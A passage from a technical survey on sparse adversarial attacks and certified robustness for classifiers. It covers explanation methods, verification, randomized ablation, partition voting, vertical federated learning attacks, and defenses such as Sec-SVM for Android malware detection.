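A method that returns only the smallest set leaves out the others. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) describes a search for the fewest pixels that preserve a network's output. In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, the search tends to select one strawberry or a few and omit the rest, although each of them influences the output. If each strawberry is enough by itself to preserve the decision, an attacker who can only cover parts of the image has to cover all of them to change it. Someone who saw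 only the search result might wrongly think that covering one would be enough.

The smallest set may also be the wrong choice for a particular attacker. Suppose that changing feature 2 of the toy classifier costs $10 and changing any other feature costs $1. The smallest flipping set, features 1 and 2, then costs $11, while features 1, 3 and 4 cost only $3. Allagan and colleagues searched for the lowest-cost edits to phishing sites for this reason. If the attacker can't change feature 1 at all, the only one of the eight minimal flipping sets they can still use is features 2 to 6.

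Ranking the features by importance doesn't solve the problem, because a ranking scores each feature separately. Gradient saliency gives a score of zero to two features that flip the decision only together, as with the classifier 1 − 2x₁x₂ in the section on attacks. Shapley values, the basis of SHAP scores, average over combinations, but they can fail too. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) gives an example with four 0/1 features and two minimal flipping sets: feature 2 alone, and features 1 and 4 together. Feature 4 has a Shapley value of exactly 0, while feature 3, which is in neither set, has a value of 0.083. Feature 4's value is 0 because fixing it makes the other class less likely if feature 2 is already fixed and more likely if feature 1 is, and the effects cancel out.

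In another of his examples, three features can each flip the decision alone, and a fourth belongs to no minimal set. The fourth has the largest Shapley value, so a defender who secured the top-ranked feature would gain nothing. These classifiers are small and constructed, so they don't show how often rankings are misleading in practice.

Anchor, a popular explanation tool, looks for sets of features that fix a decision whatever values the other features take, but it relies on samples. Marques-Silva reports an exact check of its answers for boosted trees on five datasets. On one dataset, 3% of the reported sets failed to fix the decision, but on the other four, between 80.5% and 99.7% failed. The check allowed every combination of feature values, including some that may never occur, and a later study that excluded some impossible combinations found fewer failures. Even so, a defender who secured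 the features that Anchor listed would often still have been open to attack through the others.

Attacks have the opposite weakness. A successful attack proves that its features form a flipping set, but it doesn't show which other sets would also work. The combined results of many attacks can also reflect the search method rather than the model. When Carter and colleagues plotted where the chosen pixels lay in CIFAR-10 images, those for one network clustered along the bottom edge because of how their algorithm broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. Their faster algorithm found different sets on the same data, mostly near the edges. All of these sets passed the masking test, but neither plot showed every region that contained enough evidence for the network's decision.

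Finally, a single input may not be typical. An attacker must control two features to change the decision on the all-ones input, but only one for 31 of the toy classifier's 36 malicious inputs. To describe a model's attack surface, a defender has to combine the sets from many inputs, as Cascioli and colleagues did, and weight them by how likely those inputs are.

### How far exact computation scales

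Exact methods avoid most of these problems where they are fast enough. For random forests and boosted trees, programs can find minimal sets in practice, and the previous section described an exact search for the smallest flipping set. Exact methods are much harder to apply to neural networks. To prove that a set is sufficient, a program called a verifier has to show that no change to the other features would change the decision, and the time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

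Bassan and Katz tested networks with 784 input pixels but only 40 neurons in their two main hidden layers, and they chose images on which the networks were unsure. By the duality, every sufficient set must contain each pixel that flips the decision by itself and at least one pixel from each pair that flips it together. They used this to calculate a lower limit on the size of the smallest sufficient set. After an hour per image, the sets they had found were on average at most 1.61 times the smallest possible size for handwritten digits and 1.19 times for pictures of clothing.

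The lower limit can be below the true minimum. In the toy classifier, the only flipping pair is features 1 and 2, so the method proves only that a sufficient set needs at least one feature, although it needs two.

Limiting the size of the changes makes it feasible to analyze larger networks. Huang and Marques-Silva computed minimal sufficient sets for networks with 300 neurons, compared with about 20 in earlier work. The 300-neuron networks were designed to avoid aircraft collisions and had only five input features. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) also uses a verifier to remove features one at a time, and speeds this up by starting with a simplified network and adding detail where necessary.

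*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) tests the largest networks so far, with up to 230,000 neurons. Its program reuses work from one test to the next and limits each test to 60 seconds. If the verifier neither finds an attack nor rules one out in that time, the program marks the feature as unknown. When the unknown features and those for which the verifier found an attack are all held fixed, limited changes to the remaining features cannot change the decision. The table gives averages over ten images for the smaller networks and three for the larger ones.

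| Data | Neurons | Largest change per feature | Features to hold fixed | Of these, unknown | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 24,600 | 0.25 | 255 | 94 | 10 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 230,000 | 0.25 | 457 | 249 | 74 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 24,600 | 8/255 | 462 | 252 | 19 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 230,000 | 16/255 | 733 | 266 | 109 minutes |

The older approach, which keeps every unresolved feature fixed, took between 45 minutes and seven hours per image on the same networks and found no attacks. Even with the new method, the sets are large. For the larger digit network, the method holds 58% of the pixels fixed to secure the decision against an attacker who can change each of the others by only a quarter of its range. The smallest sufficient set may be much smaller, since over half of those fixed pixels are unresolved.

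These results don't show how many features an attacker needs if they can set each one to any value. De Palma and colleagues limit the size of each change, and their networks were mostly trained to resist small changes of that kind. Their program finds one sufficient set per image and doesn't list the sets that can flip the decision. For now, a complete list is realistic mainly for single decision trees and for models with few features and few possible values, such as the phishing detectors of Allagan and colleagues.

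## Proving that k features cannot change a decision

A failed attack doesn't prove that a decision is safe, because the attack may have missed a set of features that would change it. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes a cycle in which researchers propose a defence that stops the known attacks and others soon break it with a new attack.

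A certificate proves that, for one input, changing up to k features to any values cannot alter the decision. If the input has n features, this means that every set of n − k features is sufficient to determine the decision. A certificate for five features therefore shows that an attacker must control at least six. The decision may still be wrong, so the figures below count a decision as certified only if it is also correct.

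Randomized ablation and feature partition aggregation simplify the proof by using a special kind of classifier. Exact verification works on an ordinary network, but it has to show that no choice of k features can change the decision.

### Randomized ablation

Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, classify an input by making many copies of it. Each copy keeps s randomly chosen features and marks the rest as missing. A base classifier trained on such copies classifies each one, and the most common class becomes the final decision.

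An attacker who changes k features can affect a copy only if it keeps at least one of them. The share of copies that do is

Δ = 1 − C(n − k, s) / C(n, s).

Suppose that each copy keeps 10 of 100 features and the attacker changes 3. Then

Δ = 1 − (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98) = 0.273.

At worst, every affected copy that voted for the winning class switches to another class. The winner's share falls by at most 0.273, so a class that starts above 0.773 keeps more than half the votes. This holds for any base classifier, including a large neural network.

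There are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 of 100 features, so the vote has to use a sample. Levine and Feizi used 1,000 copies to find the leading class and 10,000 more to estimate its share. Their certificates therefore hold with 95% confidence rather than certainty.

The table shows how the number of pixels kept affects the result. The median certificate is the largest number of changed pixels that at least half of the test images can provably withstand, counting misclassified images as failures.

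| Images | Pixels kept | Accuracy without attack | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5 of 784 | 32.3% | None |
| MNIST | 20 of 784 | 90.3% | 3 pixels |
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| MNIST | 100 of 784 | 98.8% | 4 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 150 of 1,024 | 85.2% | 4 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 pixels |
| ImageNet | 2,000 of 50,176 | 62.5% | 11 pixels |

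Keeping more pixels makes each vote more reliable, but it also means the attacker's pixels appear in more of the copies. Ablation lowers accuracy considerably on CIFAR-10, where the same type of network classifies 93.0% of images correctly without it. On ImageNet, the many misclassified images lower the median. Among the images certified with 1,000 pixels kept, the median is 33 pixels.

Certificates also tend to be larger when the base classifier can tell which pixels are missing. A scheme that Lee and colleagues published at about the same time replaced the dropped pixels with random colours. According to Levine and Feizi, its median certificate was 4 pixels on MNIST, half of theirs, and a single colour channel of one pixel on ImageNet.

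Requiring more than half the votes is stricter than necessary when there are many classes. Each affected copy can take one vote from the winner and give one to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 2Δ is enough. In the example with 100 features, a class with 70% of the votes falls short of the required 77.3%, but if the runner-up has only 10%, its lead of 60 points exceeds the 54.7 needed. Levine and Feizi also state this version, but they used the simpler one in their experiments.

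Jia and colleagues refine the runner-up version slightly and prove that nobody can improve on it without knowing more about the base classifier. For any number of changed features above the certified number, some base classifier with the same vote shares would lose its lead. They also extend the certificate to cover whether the correct class stays among the top few. On ImageNet, the correct class provably stayed in the top three for 69.2% of images when the attacker could change five pixels.

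### Feature partition aggregation

Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, replace the random copies with a vote among models. They divide the features into separate blocks and train one model on each block.

Suppose 25 models vote 18 to 7. A changed feature belongs to only one block, so it can flip at most one vote, which narrows the gap by two. After five changes, the vote is at worst 13 to 12, and the result stands. A sixth change could reverse it. In general, the certificate is half the gap, rounded down, after subtracting one from the gap if the runner-up would win a tie. Changing several features in the same block still flips at most one vote, so in this example even full control of five blocks would not be enough.

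With more than two classes, a simple vote count ignores which of the two leading classes the other models prefer. Suppose that 11 models choose class A, 7 choose B and 7 choose C, and that A wins ties. Three changes could put B ahead of A by 10 votes to 8, so the certificate is only two features. Hammoudeh and Lowd therefore add a run-off, in which every model picks between the two leading classes. If the supporters of B and C all prefer A to the other, A wins the run-off 18 to 7. The attacker now needs at least four changes, enough to push A into third place and out of the run-off, so the certificate rises to three.

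The guarantee also covers features that an attacker corrupted in the training data. An attacker who controls one sensor can falsify its readings in every training record as well as in the input being classified. This may ruin the model that uses the sensor, but it does not affect the others. With a vote of 18 to 7, the decision stays the same even if the attacker corrupted up to five features in this way. A feature altered in both the training data and the input counts only once. The main guarantee assumes that the training labels are correct. Certificates from ablation do not cover corrupted training data.

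Hammoudeh and Lowd compared median certificates on images and two tabular datasets. In the tabular tasks, the certificate guarantees that a predicted temperature stays within 3 °C of the true value, or a predicted house price within 15%.

| Data | Features | Ablation, Levine and Feizi | Ablation, Jia and colleagues | Partition, simple vote | Partition, run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 pixels | 7 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
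| MNIST | 784 pixels | 8 | 10 | 9 | 12 |
| Weather | 128 | 0 | 1 | 4 | – |
| House prices | 352 | 1 | 1 | 3 | – |

Part of partitioning's advantage on tabular data comes from the models, because it works with decision trees while ablation had to use linear models. Partitioning still did better when it was also restricted to linear models. The house-price certificates are weaker than the number of certified columns suggests. The original dataset has only about 80 variables, so most of the 352 columns presumably come from one-hot encoding. Switching one category changes two of these columns, so a certificate for three columns covers only one such switch.

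Partitioning takes 7 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 5.4 seconds, because it runs each model once rather than classifying 100,000 copies, but it reduces accuracy. The ensemble with a median certificate of 13 pixels classifies 62.4% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 75.0% for one with a median of 10. The ablation method of Jia and colleagues classifies 64.7% correctly at a median of 10.

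### Checking every choice of k pixels

Both methods replace the classifier. To certify an ordinary network, a verifier has to cover every set of k pixels and every combination of values they could take. A 784-pixel image of a digit has 16 billion sets of four pixels, 2.4 trillion sets of five and 320 trillion sets of six.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (Shapira, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) describes how Calzone, a verifier from 2023, avoids checking every set of k pixels separately. If no change to a block of 34 pixels can alter the decision, then no change to any four pixels in that block can alter it either. One proof therefore covers all 46,376 sets of four pixels in the block. The verifier needs a covering design, which is a collection of blocks such that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one block.

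For example, seven pixels labelled A to G form 21 pairs, and seven blocks of three cover every pair: ABC, ADF, AEG, BDG, BEF, CDE and CFG.

Calzone gives each block to a fast verifier that puts linear bounds on the network's calculations. Any block the verifier proves safe is safe, but the bounds are often too loose for it to find a proof. When it fails, Calzone covers the block with smaller ones and tries again. If Calzone gets down to a block of exactly k pixels, an exact solver either proves the block safe or finds an adversarial example.

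CoVerD, the verifier that Shapira and colleagues built on Calzone, uses better coverings whose blocks vary in size. For one digit and four changed pixels, the options included 137,561 blocks averaging 41 pixels and 292,561 blocks averaging 34. CoVerD used the smaller blocks because the fast verifier succeeded on about 94% of blocks with 34 pixels and only 66% of those with 41. The proof took 659,326 calls to the fast verifier, about one for every 24,000 sets of four pixels, and finished in 23.5 minutes on eight GPUs. CoVerD was on average 2.8 times as fast as Calzone at proving images safe against changes to four pixels and 5.1 times as fast for five. It also proved some images safe for six pixels within 42 minutes.

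When these verifiers check a block of 34 pixels, they allow all 34 to change at once, although the attacker can change only four. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) corrects this by counting only the k largest possible contributions to each bound. On the toy classifier's all-ones input, the margin is 6.5. Changing every feature could reduce it by 12, so a bound that allows this cannot prove the decision safe. If only one feature may change, the margin can fall by at most 5, which proves the decision safe.

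The permitted inputs do not form a convex set, but a linear function has the same minimum over them as over their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them. The new bound computes that minimum exactly, so any error comes from approximating the network itself, and that error can be large. Without a covering design, the bound could not prove any image safe against even one changed pixel on four of the eight networks tested. Combining it with CoVerD made the hardest tests, which allowed up to six changed pixels, 1.24 to 7.07 times faster, with a geometric mean of 3.16.

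The verifier in *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) can also divide the work by assuming that certain pixels are among those changed and letting the rest of the attacker's k pixels fall anywhere. If it proves the decision safe against every attack that includes pixels 1 and 3, it can skip all larger sets that contain both. It samples a few cases to predict whether this approach or a covering design will be faster. With half an hour per image, it proved 641 of 740 cases safe against five changed pixels, compared with 375 for the convex-hull method. Some of that lead comes from checking many cases at once on the GPU, which the older program can't do.

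These networks are small. The ones tested with up to six changed pixels have between 384 and 4,504 neurons. On the largest network, with 34,688 neurons, Deng and colleagues tested only three changed pixels and proved eight of nine digits safe, taking 13 minutes each on average. On a CIFAR-10 network, they proved four of five images safe against changes to three pixels.

### How far certificates fall short of attacks

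Before verifying an image, Deng and colleagues attacked it with σ-zero and set it aside if the attack succeeded within the pixel limit, so their results compare attack and proof on the same networks and images. The table combines the results for the 11 digit and clothing networks that they tested with all four limits, covering 1,058 correct decisions.

| Pixels the attacker may change | Attack succeeded | Proved safe | Undecided |
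|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 118 | 940 | 0 |
| 4 | 209 | 839 | 10 |
| 5 | 318 | 641 | 99 |
| 6 | 412 | 367 | 279 |

With three pixels, every decision that withstood the attack was proven safe. With six, about a quarter remain undecided, because each additional pixel multiplies the number of sets of pixels to check by more than 100. Still, 61% of the decisions are provably safe against five changed pixels, so for most decisions an attacker must change at least six.

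Randomized ablation leaves a much wider gap between the certificate and the attack. Levine and Feizi's MNIST classifier has a median certificate of 8 pixels, and their attack on it needed a median of 31, so the median number of pixels an attacker needs could be anywhere from 9 to 31. The same attack needs 9 pixels on an ordinary network. Levine and Feizi take the closeness of 8 and 9 as a sign that the certificate is tight, but those two figures describe different classifiers.

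Much of this gap comes from the method itself. When each copy keeps 45 of 784 pixels, changing 12 pixels affects 51% of the copies, so the method can't certify more than 11, even if all the copies originally voted for the right class. The calculation assumes that every affected copy switches to the wrong class, but the classifier will often still label a copy with one altered pixel and 44 genuine ones correctly. The proof by Jia and colleagues that their certificate can't be improved shows only that some base classifier would fail beyond the certified number, and that classifier need not be the one in use.

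The attack may also have overstated the number. It used only the classifier's outputs, was run on just 275 images, and might have missed smaller sets of features. Sampling adds a little to the gap. In *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) study the wider family of methods that classify randomly altered copies of an input. They report a persistent gap between certified and measured robustness, and reduce it partly by using less conservative confidence intervals.

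A classifier with certificates is not necessarily harder to attack than one without. On two MNIST networks without certificates, the attack by Cinà and colleagues changed a median of 22 and 13 pixels. Both figures are above 12, the best median certificate in Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison. A better attack could lower the medians of 22 and 13 but not the certified median of 12.

### Why voting needs redundant features

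Two inputs from different classes can both have a certificate for k features only if they differ in more than 2k features, so certification requires some redundancy. Suppose they differ in ten. Changing five of those features in the first input to match the second produces the same point as changing the other five in the second to match the first. The classifier can give that point only one class, so the two inputs can't both have a certificate for five features.

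Ablation and partitioning require much more, because the classifier must identify the class from a small part of the input. Ablation can certify ten changes only if fewer than half of the copies contain a changed feature. If the input has many features, each copy can keep at most about 6.7% of them, since the chance that a copy omits all ten changed features is then 0.933¹⁰, or about 0.5. Partitioning needs at least 20 models to certify ten changes, so the average block has at most 5% of the features.

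Images can often be classified from a small fraction of their pixels. Levine and Feizi's base classifier correctly classified 68% of CIFAR-10 test images from 50 random pixels, about 5% of each image. The networks that Carter and colleagues trained on whole images classified only 10% correctly from a random 5% of the pixels, no better than guessing. A network has to be trained on incomplete images to use the information in so few pixels. Each model in Hammoudeh and Lowd's best CIFAR-10 ensemble uses only about nine pixels.

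How the features are divided into blocks can also affect how many predictions are certified. Neighbouring pixels contain much of the same information, so Hammoudeh and Lowd spread each block evenly across the image. Compared with random blocks, this raised the share of certified images by up to 15.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11.9 on MNIST. They found no consistent benefit on tabular data, which has no such spatial layout.

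Tables with few features are harder to certify. With 41 features, as in the intrusion-detection data, a certificate against five changes allows each copy to keep at most five features, and at five, 99.7% of the copies must vote for the same class. Keeping only one feature per copy lowers the required share to 62.2%, but each vote then relies on that feature alone. Partitioning would need at least ten models. With ten, each would get about four features, and all of them would have to agree. If one feature holds nearly all the information about the class, only the model whose block contains it can do much better than guess.

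A classifier can be robust even if small parts of the input reveal little about its class. Suppose that an input consists of 50 pairs of 0/1 features. In class A, the two features in each pair are equal, and in class B they differ. The first feature of each pair is random, so no single feature carries any information about the class. A classifier that counts the equal pairs can withstand 24 changed features, because at least 26 pairs stay correct. Ablation can certify robustness to at most two changes, however many features each copy keeps, because small copies rarely contain a complete pair and large ones are too likely to contain a changed feature. Partitioning can certify 24, but only if whoever designs the partition knows which features are paired and keeps each pair together. Correlation within a class can give an attacker more ways to change a decision, but in this example it is the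 only evidence the classifier has.

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) presents Box-NN, a classifier that does not use voting. It represents each class by boxes, which specify a range of values for each feature. An input's distance from a box is the number of features outside the box's ranges, and the nearest box determines the class. Changing one feature changes each distance by at most one. If the nearest box is three features away and the nearest box of another class is 12 away, four changes can at worst make the distances 7 and 8, so the decision cannot change. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, Box-NN improved on earlier certificates over a wide range of limits on how many pixels the attacker may change.

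Pal and colleagues also prove that a classifier can withstand k changed features only if nearly all the inputs of at least one class lie in a small part of the space of possible inputs. If the classifier assigns at most half of the space to that class, this part can take up at most a fraction 2·exp(−k²/n) of the space, where n is the number of features. For 12 of 784 pixels, the formula gives more than 1, so it sets no limit. For 100 pixels, the limit is about six millionths.

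## Designing systems that a few features cannot decide

A certificate for k features treats every feature as equally open to attack, but in most real systems some features are harder to change than others. A fraudster can put anything on a loan application but will struggle to change the bank's own records. The system's designer therefore has some control over which features an attacker can change and how much those features affect the decision.

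### Which features the attacker can write

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, describe an attacker by four things, abbreviated FAIL: the features they know, the learning algorithm they know, the training instances they have, and their leverage. Leverage is another name for the controllable set. It is separate from knowledge because an attacker often knows a feature but can't change it, and can sometimes influence a feature they have never seen.

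To work out an attacker's leverage, a designer asks which features the attacker can modify and what side effects each change has. One test system predicts which software vulnerabilities will be exploited, using 72 features from Twitter and public vulnerability databases. An attacker can post tweets but can't edit the databases. Posting tweets to change how often a word appears also changes the number of tweets, which is another feature.

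Researchers often don't state which features an attacker can modify. Suciu and colleagues reviewed nine published attacks and found no such statement for six of them.

They then measured the effect of leverage on the saliency map attack, using a network that classifies handwritten digits and 100 attacks per setting. They discarded every change the attack made in a border around the image.

| Pixels the attacker can change | Attacks that succeeded |
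|---|---|
| 18% | 4% |
| 41% | 34% |
| 62% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% |

The first rows exaggerate the protection because the attack chose its pixels as if it controlled the whole image, then lost the ones in the border. An attacker who knew about the border would choose only pixels it enclosed, just as the attack of Sheatsley and colleagues chose only features that were not frozen. Hiding features had a similar effect. Attackers who had never seen the outer part of the images succeeded at most 7% of the time, but this protection lasts only while that part stays secret.

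Restricting an attacker's leverage, meaning the features they can change, can also limit poisoning. Suciu and colleagues built an attack that adds altered training examples so that the classifier gets one chosen input wrong. Against Drebin, an Android malware detector, it succeeded 50% of the time with every feature available and 32% with about 40% of them. Against a system that predicts data breaches, it succeeded 63% of the time with broad leverage and 5% with limited leverage. But on CIFAR-10 photographs, attackers who could change only some of the pixels succeeded 70% to 78% of the time, compared with 70% for those with full control. The researchers think that the smaller changes disturbed the rest of the classifier less, which made the poison harder to notice.

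### When one party supplies a fixed share

In vertical federated learning, several organisations hold different features of the same people and train a model together without showing each other their data. A bank and a financial technology company might predict credit scores this way. Each organisation runs its part of the model on its own features and sends the output to a coordinator, which combines the outputs. A dishonest participant controls the same set of features on every input.

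Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *ADI*, look for adversarial dominating inputs, which are values of one participant's features that produce the class that participant wants for at least 95% of the other participant's inputs. The attacker's features, when held at those values, are almost a sufficient set for that class, so the attacker can control many decisions rather than flip just one.

In the toy classifier, suppose one party supplies feature 1 and another supplies the rest. If the first party sets feature 1 to 1, the classifier answers "malicious" on 31 of the other party's 32 possible inputs (97%). If it sets feature 1 to 0, the classifier answers "harmless" on only 27 (84%). The first party can therefore dictate "malicious" but not "harmless". If it also supplied feature 2, it could guarantee "harmless" by setting both features to 0, because the remaining weights add up to 4 and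 a "malicious" score must exceed 5.5.

The table shows how often Pang and colleagues succeeded in turning ordinary inputs from the attacker's side into dominating ones. "Limited changes" stay within each feature's usual variation.

| Data | Attacker's share of features | No changes | Limited changes | Unlimited changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with text tags | 39% | 0% | 40.0% | 45.2% |
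| Credit records | 57% | 25.0% | 54.1% | 99.0% |
| Vehicle shapes | 50% | 0.9% | 87.1% | 96.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 50% | 0.9% | 33.9% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 2.6% | 91.3% | 97.7% |

The attacker saw only the joint predictions, but a few customers helped by planting 20 known records with the other participant. Without those records, and knowing only the range of the other participant's features, the attacker still succeeded with limited changes on 15.5% of the digits and 69.3% of the CIFAR-10 images.

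A participant that holds a large enough share of the features can dominate the decision without altering its inputs. When the attacker held 14 of the 28 pixel columns in a digit image, fewer than 1% of its unaltered inputs were dominating. This rose to 50% with 18 columns and 72% with 19.

*Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the attacker more freedom. The attacker alters the 16 numbers that its part of the model sends to the coordinator, and these numbers need not correspond to any real record. In a replay attack, it resends the numbers from a genuine record that the model confidently puts in the desired class. In a generation attack, it searches for better numbers by making small changes and watching the joint prediction.

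On three two-class tasks (bankruptcies, advertising clicks and film reviews), the generation attack changed nearly 99% of decisions once the attacker supplied more than 30% of the features. It needed more than half the features for digits and CIFAR-10, and 90% for facial expressions.

An attacker who also interferes with training needs to control fewer features. Qiu and colleagues had their attacker add the same random noise to the numbers it sent for 1% of the training records in the desired class, so that the coordinator's part of the model would learn to link the noise with that class. An attacker with 10% of the features then succeeded close to 90% of the time on a two-class task. On CIFAR-10, with half the features, the success rate rose from nearly 60% to over 90%.

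The share of features a party controls is only a rough guide to its influence. In a dataset of Android apps, one party held data on permissions and the other held written descriptions. Replay succeeded 100% of the time for the party with permissions and 22% of the time for the party with descriptions, although the generation attack always worked for both. Success also depends on the original and target classes. With 30% of the features on CIFAR-10, the generation attack got 87% of horse images classified as deer but almost no ship images classified as horses.

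Adding participants to a model seems to make it safer when it shrinks the attacker's share of the features. That share shrank in Pang and colleagues' experiment, and the success rate of the limited attack on digits, with full knowledge of the model, fell from 34.5% with two participants to 3.2% with five. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, the attacker kept 10% of the features while more parties split the rest, and attacks worked at least as well with up to ten participants. Qiu and colleagues suspect that one honest party with 90% of the features can outweigh the attacker in a way that nine small ones can't.

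### Limiting what one participant can do

The simplest precaution is to keep the participants' shares balanced. On the digits, this barely affected accuracy, which stayed between 97.6% and 98.2% for every split that Pang and colleagues tried. Balance prevents a participant from dominating by accident, but most of the attacks in the table above succeeded with equal shares.

Qiu and colleagues tried normalisation, which rescales each party's numbers so that no party can dominate the decision by sending very large ones. It worked well against attackers with a small share of the features. When the attacker held 10% of the features in the bankruptcy data, the generation attack's success rate fell from over 99% to 30%. When the attacker held 30% of the pixels in the digit images, it fell from 85% to zero. Attackers with more than half the features still succeeded.

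This gain may overstate how much normalisation protects the classifier, because normalisation also disrupts the small trial changes that the attack uses to estimate a gradient. The attack can therefore fail even where some feature values would change the decision. The researchers suggest crafting the attack on another model or using a search that needs no gradient, but they tested neither. They say that their defences usually reduce accuracy, but do not give a figure for the loss from normalisation.

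They also tried dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, hoping the model would memorise fewer of the attacker's patterns. It hardly affected the attacks on the bankruptcy and advertising-click tasks. On images, strong dropout almost stopped the generation attack, but it also ruined the classifier's accuracy.

### Spreading the weight

Normalisation limits the influence of a whole party. The same idea works for single features, and here the evidence is much better. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, applied it to Drebin, whose features record whether an app contains particular strings, such as a permission, a system call or a web address. Drebin is a linear classifier, so changing K features can lower its score by at most

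|w₍₁₎| + … + |w₍K₎| ≤ K · max|wᵢ|,

where w₍₁₎ to w₍K₎ are the K largest weights. An attacker facing a margin of M must therefore change at least M / max|wᵢ| features. If the largest weight is a fifth as big, this guaranteed minimum is five times as high.

Their version, Sec-SVM, is trained in the usual way but keeps every weight between a lower and an upper limit. Its largest weight averaged 0.5, compared with about 2.5 for the original. The researchers tested both on data from about 127,000 apps, against an attacker who knew every weight. At a threshold that raised false alarms on 1% of harmless apps, the original's detection rate fell to 60% after two changes, while Sec-SVM's fell that far after 15.

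Demontis and colleagues call this an improvement of about ten times, though an increase from two to 15 is seven and a half times. The result is still solid, because no search could beat changing the permitted features in order of weight. Detection of unaltered malware fell only slightly.

The defence also changed which modifications helped the attacker most. These were mostly additions against the original classifier, such as requesting a permission the app never uses, but removals against Sec-SVM. Adding an unused permission is easy, but removing a system call means hiding code that the malware needs, and a mistake can stop the app from running.

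Spreading the weight gives influence to features that had none, a drawback this experiment couldn't reveal. Of the two ten-feature models in the section on model types, one has weights of 5, 3 and 2 followed by seven zeros, and the other has ten equal weights. An attacker who controls only the last seven features can't change the first model's decisions but can easily change the second's. Even weights are a sensible choice when the designer doesn't know which features an attacker will control. If the designer does know, it is better to put the weight on the other features.

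### Choosing features with evasion in mind

Designers usually keep the features that best separate the classes. In the Drebin tests, Demontis and colleagues kept the 10,000 features, out of more than a million, whose frequency differed most between the two classes. Evasion-aware selection adds a second criterion, the number of changes an attacker would need.

Demontis and colleagues use a rule of this kind to set the limits on Sec-SVM's weights, and it could equally be used to compare sets of features. They maximise

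A + λS,

where A is the detection rate without an attack, S is the average detection rate as the attacker changes one feature, then two, and so on up to some maximum, and λ sets how much security counts.

Suppose one feature alone detects 97% of attacks, while ten weaker features together detect 95% and fail only after five changes. With a maximum of ten changes, S is 0 for the single feature and 0.38 for the ten. At λ = 0.1, the ten features score 0.988 and the single feature scores 0.970. At λ = 0.01, the value Demontis and colleagues used, the single feature scores higher, at 0.970 to 0.954. Whoever applies the rule must still decide how much accuracy to give up for security when choosing λ.

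An attacker can respond by studying the new set of features and attacking again. S should therefore come from an attack designed with knowledge of the final model, as it did for Sec-SVM. If the attack is weak, the rule will favour features that hinder only that attack.

### Features the attacker has to keep

Some features are hard to change because any working version of the attack must keep them. These are called conserved features. For example, malware that sends text messages needs permission to send them.

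Demontis and colleagues came close to testing this idea when they trained a version of Sec-SVM on manifest features alone. An Android app declares its permissions and components in its manifest file, and their attacker could add entries to this file but not remove any. The manifest-only version detected significantly less unaltered malware than the full version, and it was still vulnerable because the attacker could add entries that the classifier associated with harmless apps.

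In theory, a classifier with no negative weights would remove this weakness if the attacker can only add features. Every addition would raise the score or leave it unchanged, so no flipping set would exist. But such a classifier could not treat any feature as evidence that an app is benign. The permissions a genuine messaging app requests would raise its score as much as they raise the score of malware, and none of its other features could lower it. Demontis and colleagues did not test a classifier of this kind, so its loss of accuracy on Drebin's data is unknown.

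Designers can also identify conserved features only for the attacks they have thought of. Drebin inspects an app without running it, so it misses code that the app downloads or decrypts later. An attacker who delivers the harmful code this way no longer needs to keep its traces in the app file.

### Training on attacks that change few features

Adversarial training keeps the same features and trains the model on altered inputs with their correct labels. It can raise the number of features an attacker needs, as adversarial boosting did for decision trees. That protection may not extend to other attacks, and it did not for the network trained against Sparse-PGD. Adversarial training can also reduce performance on unaltered inputs, as it did for the fraud detectors of Melo and colleagues.

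Training against the wrong kind of attack may give no protection. Pang and colleagues trained their shared models on standard adversarial examples, then made new dominating inputs for the trained models. The table compares how successful limited changes were when the attacker knew the whole model.

| Data | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs with text tags | 42.8% | 34.9% |
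| Credit records | 87.6% | 96.0% |
| Vehicle shapes | 87.9% | 89.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 34.5% | 33.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.9% | 97.9% |

Security improved modestly on the tagged photographs, but accuracy fell by four percentage points. On the other datasets, accuracy fell by about one point or less and security barely improved.

Further training on the dominating inputs looked better. It neutralised 64% of the known ones for digits and 94% for CIFAR-10, and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. But Pang and colleagues did not run new attacks on the retrained models, and they doubt that new dominating inputs can be ruled out. They also note that, with only two participants, the training works by shifting influence to the honest one, who could abuse it later.

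### Checking features against one another

A system can check inputs for inconsistent parts instead of making the classifier harder to fool. One such check tests whether an input obeys domain constraints, though attacks designed to obey them often succeed.

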